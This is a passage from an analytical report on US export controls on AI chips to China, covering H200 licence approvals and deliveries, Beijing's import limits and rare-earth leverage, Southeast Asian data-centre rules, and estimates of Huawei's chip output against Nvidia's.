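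The tariff raises substantial public money only if companies sell a great many chips. Nvidia's best quarter for licensed sales brought in $2.4 billion, so the government's share could not have been much more than $600 million. If American companies took the whole $50 billion market that Huang described, the government would receive $12.5 billion. To collect that much, it would have to approve sales on the scale that opponents most fear.

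### The licence records

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing data for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million of these chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). That was about a quarter of the chips requested, but their combined computing power was more than twice what the Center for a New American Security expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

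The committee highlighted four buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total.

| Company | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list at approval | On the list in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | No | Yes |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No | Yes |
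| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No | Yes |

The dates in the table come from Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in February 2026, quickly withdrew the change and listed them again in June. Tencent was therefore the only one of the four on the list when BIS approved the sales, and the chips approved for it made up 17 percent of the total. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not forbid exports, but the January policy excludes military users. Outlook India (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share going to listed companies "astonishing". He doubted that BIS had done a serious security review.

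According to Hindustan Times (2026), ByteDance got approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD, and Tencent's total was split the same way. The ride-hailing company DiDi could buy 24,780 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. Because 75,000 comes up so often, BIS may have been limiting what each buyer could get from each supplier.

Two lesser-known companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, have caused more suspicion. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, says both are "fake companies" that serve as fronts for smuggling. *New York Times* reporters found that the companies' addresses were empty offices and that both had ownership links to firms under US sanctions. Mast has not shown that either company smuggled chips, and he mentioned BIS approval of sales through them only as a possibility.

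### From approvals to deliveries

Most of these approvals had led to no deliveries for months. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official testified that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few shipments" had taken place, the South China Morning Post reported. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) puts these shipments at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July.

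Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. This figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, including the H200. If all of these products were H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000, or a tenth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together.

A Reuters report cited by Financial Express is hard to reconcile with that estimate. According to the report, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the quarter's licensed sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the reported number is too high.

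On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia repeated this two days later in response to the committee's records, adding that its licences had come with strict conditions and limited volumes.

Politicians have sometimes blurred the difference between approvals and sales. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If she meant the H200 licences, her figure is close to the number of approvals and includes AMD's chips.

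### Did dependence hold?

Nvidia's record in China is the best available test of the dependence argument. In October 2025 Huang said the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" and blamed American policy. But the market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments in China at 34 percent in the first half of 2026.

The two figures probably measure different things. Huang was describing Nvidia's sales of its main data centre chips at a time when it had almost none in China. IDC's figure is a share of shipments for a later period, and it counts a cheap, weak card the same as a powerful one. Licensed H200s can account for very little of the 34 percent, since Nvidia had barely started to deliver them by the end of June. The rest may have been less powerful products that needed no licence, older stock from distributors or chips that arrived through unofficial channels.

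Companies keep using the Nvidia chips they already own, so even the lower figure does not prove that Chinese developers have left CUDA. Judging by IDC's figure, many still seem to buy Nvidia products when they can get them, which supports Huang's claim about what engineers prefer.

The timing of the collapse also gives him some support. By his account, Nvidia still had nearly the whole market after the controls of 2022 and 2023, because it kept designing chips that met the limits. Its share collapsed only in 2025, the year Washington restricted the H20. Limits that still allowed a useful chip had apparently kept Chinese customers on Nvidia hardware for more than two years.

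But Nvidia's H20 sales to China did not recover after the US government licensed them in August 2025. Sales under those licences came to $60 million, compared with $4.6 billion in a single quarter before the restriction. By early 2026, Nvidia was telling investors that it could not offer a competitive data centre chip that both governments would approve. Its near-monopoly had not stopped Beijing from steering companies towards Chinese suppliers, even when those suppliers' chips were weaker.

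Huang can reply that Washington caused this by showing it might cut off even a chip designed to comply with its rules. If so, a steady policy from the start might have kept the market, though adopting one now might not win it back. His opponents think Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out anyway as soon as Huawei could replace it. Nvidia is no longer counting on returning soon. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no sales of data centre computing products to China.

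## How China and the countries in between respond

Chinese leaders described dependence on foreign technology as a danger years before Washington restricted AI chips. They now promote Chinese accelerators and limit imports even of the Nvidia chips that the United States allows China to buy. They also use China's hold on rare earths to discourage further export controls. Several other governments want American chips without giving up Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule has made that harder, especially in Singapore and Malaysia.

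### Beijing's objections

In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), President Xi Jinping called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger". He compared an internet company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation, which might collapse at the first blow. Xi gave the speech more than six years before the first AI chip controls. He also opposed isolation and said China would stay open to foreign companies that obeyed its laws.

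Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the party leadership to master high-end chips and build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He wanted the state to help through tax policy, public spending and government purchasing.

Chinese officials also argue that the controls are meant to hold back the country's development, with national security as a pretext. In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry objected to a US warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. The warning covered even Chinese companies using the chips inside China. The BIS press release first said that using them anywhere violated US export controls. By the time the ministry objected, BIS had changed it to warn only of the risks, but the ministry considered the guidance just as discriminatory as before, according to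 *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025), a report in the state-run Global Times.

Some American proposals support this charge. John Moolenaar's plan to cap China's AI compute at 10 percent of America's, for example, would restrict shopping apps as well as weapons research. But the ministry does not address the American argument that China's army gets much of its AI from civilian companies.

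China can object to the controls without asking to buy the chips. Its Commerce Ministry denied that Washington had released the H20 at China's request. When a reporter asked in November 2026 whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced American chips, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun only referred back to China's position on export controls, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

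### Turning away the H20 and H200

On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let the H20 back into China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip, hidden features that would let an outsider track, control or disable it. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, which cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. The notice also cited unnamed experts who said the technology for remote shutdown was mature, but it gave no technical evidence about the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

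A summons carries no penalty, but Chinese companies knew restrictions could follow, because the same regulator had failed the American memory maker Micron in a 2023 cybersecurity review. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other companies became wary of buying them. By mid-August 2025, authorities had also sent companies notices advising against the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

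Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth. This argument helped win support for the policy in Washington, but it also gave Beijing a reason to refuse the chip. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism rose sharply after the remarks.

Beijing then guaranteed Chinese suppliers some customers. Since November 2025, new data centres that receive any state money may use only Chinese AI chips. A month later, the government began requiring chipmakers to use at least 50 percent Chinese equipment when they add capacity. The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026) lists both measures.

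Policy on the more powerful H200 changed several times in 2026:

| 2026 | What happened | H200s involved |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Customs officials told agents that the chip could not enter China | None |
| Late January | Beijing approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than 400,000 |
| May | The US had cleared about ten buyers, but Beijing was still blocking deliveries | None delivered |
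| July | Beijing planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers | Possibly under 200,000 in total |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent received chips on the mainland | About 10,000 each |

The January entries come from The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*, and the May entry comes from The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. The July figure comes from The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), and the August deliveries are reported in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Those deliveries totaled at most 5 percent of what Beijing had approved in January.

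The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately. It wants companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, but the city does not have enough power to run them. Tom's Hardware calculates that 100,000 H200s, the most that Washington reportedly let one company buy, would need about 125 megawatts. Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 megawatts in total. At the same rate, the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong would need about 750 megawatts, so companies could not have run them all there.

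### Why refuse chips during a shortage?

China gives up a great deal of computing power by refusing the chips. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If Beijing allowed 200,000, it would be refusing about 680,000, or 1.7 times the number of H200-equivalents that the Center for a New American Security expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

Individual Chinese companies would rather have Nvidia's chips, and ordered more than 2 million H200s before either Washington or Beijing had cleared them. A company that buys from Nvidia has little reason to consider how the same order, placed with Huawei, could have helped Huawei find faults in its hardware or given programmers a reason to learn its CANN software. Ding and Dafoe would call this an externality, and Beijing uses import limits to make companies take it into account.

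As long as Huawei sells every accelerator it can make, Beijing's blocking of Nvidia's H200 does not put more Huawei chips in data centres. Any benefit comes later, if new Chinese factories find customers whose software already runs on Chinese chips. Beijing also has good reason to doubt that American supplies will last, because Washington has reversed its policy on the H20 more than once.

Renting chips abroad made refusal easier, because Chinese companies could train models on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia while Huawei kept much of the market at home. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The November rule threatens this arrangement. When markets opened the next day, shares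 in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, China's largest foundry, rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt the companies that need computing power and help those that make Chinese chips.

Beijing's exceptions match the needs of its leading AI developers. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on Chinese chips but still mostly train new ones on Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried and failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies that want H200s must explain why they can't use a Chinese chip. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* see the policy as a way to ease the training bottleneck while Chinese chipmakers catch up.

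The exceptions also suggest that Beijing does not treat backdoors as a reason for a total ban. Officials let ByteDance and Tencent have the chips even though both companies hold data on hundreds of millions of people. They may still worry about depending on the chips on a large scale or using them in government systems. The tracking requirement in the proposed Chip Security Act would make concerns about backdoors harder to dismiss.

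### Rare earths as counter-pressure

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets, car motors, electronics and weapons. In 2025 its export restrictions caused shortages at American car suppliers within weeks. According to analysts in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026), this helped bring President Trump to negotiate with Xi.

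On 9 October 2025, three weeks before the two leaders met in South Korea, Beijing added five more elements to its controls, announced extra scrutiny of exports for semiconductor use and required some foreign producers to follow Chinese rules if they used Chinese materials. The last measure works much like the American foreign direct product rule. It weakens Beijing's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of one country's law in other countries, because China has claimed a similar power.

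China suspended the October measures under the truce that followed, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. It also suspended its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had imposed in response to American semiconductor controls. E15's *Čína po summitu s Trumpem uvolňuje vývoz strategických surovin do USA*, a Czech report from November 2025, gives 27 November 2026 as the end of the ban's suspension, while Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* gives November 2027.

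The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington would add no new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals. Neither side was satisfied even before the November rule. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than expected.

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the rule on 17 November by promising countermeasures "if the US persists", without naming any, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi and Trump met two days later, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Chinese summary of their talks did not mention chips.

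This restraint makes sense if China gains more from threatening to cut off critical minerals than from doing so. A cutoff would hurt American manufacturers quickly, but it would also end the truce and give other countries more reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. Trump was already promoting deals to reduce dependence on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals when he met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan on 17 November.

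### The October 2026 draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. The draft would also require licences for the design technology of AI chips that combine several pieces of silicon in one package, as most leading accelerators do.

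China's planned export curbs would require a licence for large language models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (weights) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and use. Chinese regulators define important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Technology already published as open source would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and new open-source exports would go through simpler procedures such as automatic licences.

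The Commerce Ministry says the controls would prevent misuse of AI and do not target any country. Beijing took comments until 15 November but immediately required companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list and suggests officials want the data before they decide what to license.

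China has used this list mainly for industries in which other countries depend on China, such as rare earth processing and battery materials. Its AI technology gives it much less leverage, because American companies have strong models and anyone can keep using the open Chinese models already released. The controls may do more to keep valuable technology in the country, because registration also covers sales of intellectual property and foreign takeovers. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the same list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

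The draft could also affect Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because it treats installing a covered model on a foreign server as an export. A Chinese developer that wanted to run a closed 2-trillion-parameter model in a large Malaysian data centre might need a Chinese licence for the model, while the data centre needed American authorisation for the computing power.

### Singapore: billed in one place, used in another

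Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's recorded sales in 2025 but only about 1 percent of the chips in use, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. If the two percentages are comparable, about 95 percent of the hardware sold through Singapore ends up elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says most of that hardware never enters the country.

Many international companies handle their purchasing in Singapore. An American cloud company could order servers through its Singapore office and have them sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, and the sale would count as Singaporean because the bill went there. The gap between sales and use is therefore not in itself evidence of smuggling. But when goods ship this way, the government with authority over the buyer may never see them and has to rely on what the buyer declares about their destination.

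Singapore prosecutes companies that break its own laws, including laws against false declarations, but it does not enforce other countries' export controls. It says it will act against companies that use the country to evade foreign rules. After the November rule, Wong offered to help with American checks on companies in Singapore, and said the government already tracks how data centres there use their chips. Singapore had helped with one such inspection in June 2025, at the cloud company Megaspeed. Both countries are investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion of chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

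Singapore is also dissatisfied with the cooperation. Its Home Affairs Ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI gave its investigators little help despite repeated requests, especially over the American server maker Supermicro, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

Singapore's main concern about the rule is access to chips for its own companies. The telecoms company Singtel runs a small AI data centre that serves only customers in Singapore, mostly public bodies and research agencies. Singtel has installed 4 of the planned 6 megawatts and says it will get the necessary clearance and licences. An American cloud company next door could import the same chips without a licence if its supplier filed the required reports. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, the economist Ramkishen Rajan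 says, "So two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules."

BIS may trust American parent companies more because it can punish them more easily. The exemption still gives those companies a commercial advantage, and it encourages Singaporean customers to rent chips from them instead of buying their own.

### Malaysia: permits, disclosure and investment

Malaysia has more to lose, because so much of its recent investment is in data centres. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), 35 percent of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). It has approved 117 data centres, of which 55 were operating in November.

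Many data centres in Southeast Asia depend on Chinese business. The investment bank Natixis estimates that more than 45 percent of operating data centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has Chinese owners or tenants, compared with about 15 percent in Singapore. Its central estimate for those three countries and Indonesia together is 32 percent, but many tenants are unknown, and the share would be 63 percent if all of them were Chinese. In a cost model in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026), an operator that buys Nvidia B200 chips mostly with borrowed money must rent them out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. Losing one large tenant could therefore push such an operator into loss.

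The damage to the whole economy would be smaller. In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, data centres would be disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction would be postponed, cutting economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. American cloud companies are behind much of the construction, and the rule favours them.

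Malaysia had begun to tighten its controls before the November rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export powerful American AI chips or move them through the country. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many accelerators they import. He later said the requirement would cover only chips under US export controls. Parliament may receive a bill in 2027, so the disclosure rules will probably come too late for the 90-day American deadline in February.

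In the meantime, the ministry does not know how much computing power Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Operators never had to report their customers, and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Some rent out only space and electricity to companies that bring their own servers. An analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) points out that these operators may not know who ends up using the chips.

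Malaysia's treatment of Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, changed within two weeks. On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate it. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the company bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Malaysia was investigating the unit by 18 November. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related organisations on the Entity List, and Malaysia had its investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve them.

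Other governments in the region have also avoided confrontation. Thailand's commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, said her government was looking for ways to reduce the risks, but that the affected Southeast Asian countries had not formally discussed a joint response, according to VOV's *Singapore, Malaysia, Thái Lan ứng phó quy định kiểm soát chip AI*.

### Taiwan and the Gulf states

Taiwan is in a different position because it makes the chips. It also has its own security reasons for controlling the technology, since China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

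Taiwan uses its own laws to protect chip technology, as well as following American ones. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to send them controlled high-tech goods. Two months later, prosecutors charged three people under the National Security Act and other laws with stealing secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. The case involved a Japanese equipment supplier, not a Chinese buyer, which suggests that Taiwan is protecting its own industry as well as supporting American policy.

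The Gulf states have secured chips through direct agreements with Washington. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Counting each GB300 as one B300, that is about 158 times the computing power that triggers the 2026 rule on Chinese tenants.

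In return, Gulf governments promised to invest heavily in the United States and protect the technology. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment as it prepared for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. Such an agreement can give a country many more chips than it would get under general rules, but its access depends on good relations with whoever is US president. It also works better with a few state-backed companies than in a market like Malaysia's, where dozens of private operators choose their own tenants.

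### Whose law applies in Johor?

Okun and Viterale write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that governments in Southeast Asia have long told Washington and Beijing not to make them choose sides. The November rule makes the choice harder to avoid. A Malaysian company may own its servers, keep them in the state of Johor and rent them to a Chinese customer without breaking any Malaysian law, yet still need permission from a US agency.

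Guo Jiakun raised this objection to the rule on 17 November. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* quotes him as accusing Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries through "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

Washington can answer that nobody has a right to American technology and that buyers accept export law when they order it. This is fair for future orders but less convincing for chips that operators bought before November 2026, because BIS had told companies for years that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network.

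American officials cannot police a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's help, but they can stop it from getting new chips. As long as the world's computing power grows quickly, an operator without access to new hardware soon falls behind. Even critics of the rule therefore have a strong reason to comply. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November, "We will comply". The planned disclosure law would go further by making Malaysian officials collect information on chips because American law controls those chips.

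China may also try to penalize companies for complying with American export controls. In April 2026 its government issued regulations against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction" that let officials deny people entry, expel them or seize their assets. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the regulations could apply when American export controls affect trade outside the United States. A year earlier, the Commerce Ministry had warned that companies enforcing American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate Chinese sanctions law. If Beijing took the same view of the November rule, an operator in Johor that dropped a Chinese tenant to keep its supply of Nvidia chips could face penalties in China.

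## Can China make enough chips of its own?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Chinese factories could soon replace the chips Washington withholds, export controls would lose Nvidia customers and achieve little. Otherwise, every American chip sold to China adds computing power the country would lack. The H200s and AMD chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 come to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

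### Counting Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from the amount of memory the company could obtain, since every accelerator needs memory. Its estimate was 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number.

Those chips can be converted into H100-equivalents by dividing their TPP by the H100's 15,824. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, or about 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C has a higher TPP of 12,500, or 0.79 of an H100. This is based on a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says a system of 384 910Cs performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 781 trillion per chip.

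| Chip | Likely source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Low-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

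Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or an average of 3.9 H100s per chip. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 3.8 percent of Nvidia's total, and the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei is 6 percent.

Foreign memory accounts for 43 percent of Huawei's total, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei's stockpile of that memory will run out in 2026. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM supply about 0.5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia does. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to reach about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2028, with just under 1 million H100-equivalents against Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

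The 1 percent projection leaves out chips with low-bandwidth memory, such as Huawei's 950PR. Including the 950PR would raise Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei plans a 960PR for late 2027, so the projection will be too low if that chip is also made without high-bandwidth memory.

McGuire reached a similar conclusion for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. In his main scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Even in an aggressive scenario that doubles all three numbers, Huawei's computing power falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

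McGuire's main scenario was too low for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips and SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 match his aggressive scenario. The Center for a New American Security's forecast of 390,000 H200-equivalents from all Chinese factories in 2026 also looks too low. Supporters of controls have therefore tended to underestimate Chinese production by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the roughly 25-fold gap with Nvidia.

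Comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone also understates the American lead. Google's TPUs added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that Nvidia will make only a third of the 26 million AI accelerators shipped worldwide in 2027, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*.

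### The memory shortage

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the American ban took effect. Their main hope for a domestic replacement is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 percent of the company's HBM3E chips worked in October 2026, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

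Morgan Stanley is more optimistic and believes CXMT began mass production in November with a yield of about 40 percent, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says the same product is still in an early trial run and that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume.

Raising the yield from 25 to 70 percent would give CXMT 2.8 times as much usable memory from the same wafers, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. CXMT also needs to devote far more wafers to HBM. Epoch AI uses forecasts that CXMT will increase them from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei will receive 75 percent of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese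 chip designers compete for memory.

More memory will not shrink the gap in computing power by the same proportion, because Nvidia is also getting more computing power out of each gigabyte:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

This gives a gap in computing power of roughly 200-fold for 2026 (73 × 2.7) and 100-fold for 2028 (11 × 9). Chinese suppliers would close most of the memory gap, but the gap in computing power would only halve.

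Huawei's plans make this harder. The Ascend 960 will have twice the computing speed of the 950, but its 288 gigabytes of memory will be three times that of the 96-gigabyte 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026. The same amount of memory would therefore support a third less computing power in 960s than in 950DTs.

Epoch AI also tested a much larger expansion, in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

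### Transistor density and yield

SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's logic dies, has no EUV lithography machines. It prints fine patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet machines, and each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, which fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this roughly twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

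Even the older machines could become scarce. The Match Act would stop sales of new ones to China, and Freedom Bunker cites South Korean estimates that Chinese factories would run out of spare machines around 2029. The shortage would also slow the expansion of memory production.

Yield is a separate problem, because it falls steeply as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. By the earlier yield formula, about 18 percent of the 910C's roughly 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35 percent of the 950's dies, which measure about 400 square millimetres.

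Huawei appears to have made the 950's dies smaller for this reason, which left the chip with a TPP 36 percent below the 910C's. McGuire sees the decline as a sign that SMIC may be struggling and that TSMC may have made most of the dies in earlier Ascends. Huawei's phone chips also compete with its accelerators for SMIC's capacity, and the phone chips' smaller dies are more profitable to make, according to SemiAnalysis.

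New plants could ease the shortage of logic dies. In 2025, Geopolitechs relayed a *Financial Times* report that three plants for Huawei were under construction and that their combined output would exceed what SMIC was then producing on comparable lines. However, extra logic dies can't be made into accelerators without memory. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts that memory will remain the tightest limit, so Huawei would make fewer chips than forecast if logic dies or packaging ran short first.

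### Software

Huawei's less mature software helps explain why its chips fall short of their specifications. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. Its rated total processing performance (TPP) is 79 percent as high. DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help.

Better software could raise performance without new factories. Epoch AI cites tests in which one program for running models produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and another produced 9,228 on the same Nvidia hardware. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to find similar gains on Huawei's chips, and the 950 makes this easier by supporting CUDA's style of programming.

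In December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Huawei's chip division says leading AI labs consider Nvidia's CUDA software less important than they did two years ago, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports. Huawei has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's code is some evidence that software is becoming less of a barrier to running models on Huawei's chips, if not yet to training them.

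### How Huawei compensates

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them together. Each chip in its 384-chip CloudMatrix system is roughly a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the whole system is almost twice as fast on paper as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Huawei plans to ship an 8,192-chip system in late 2026.

All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Programmers must therefore arrange the work so that chips communicate mostly with their neighbours. Larger systems also need more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail.

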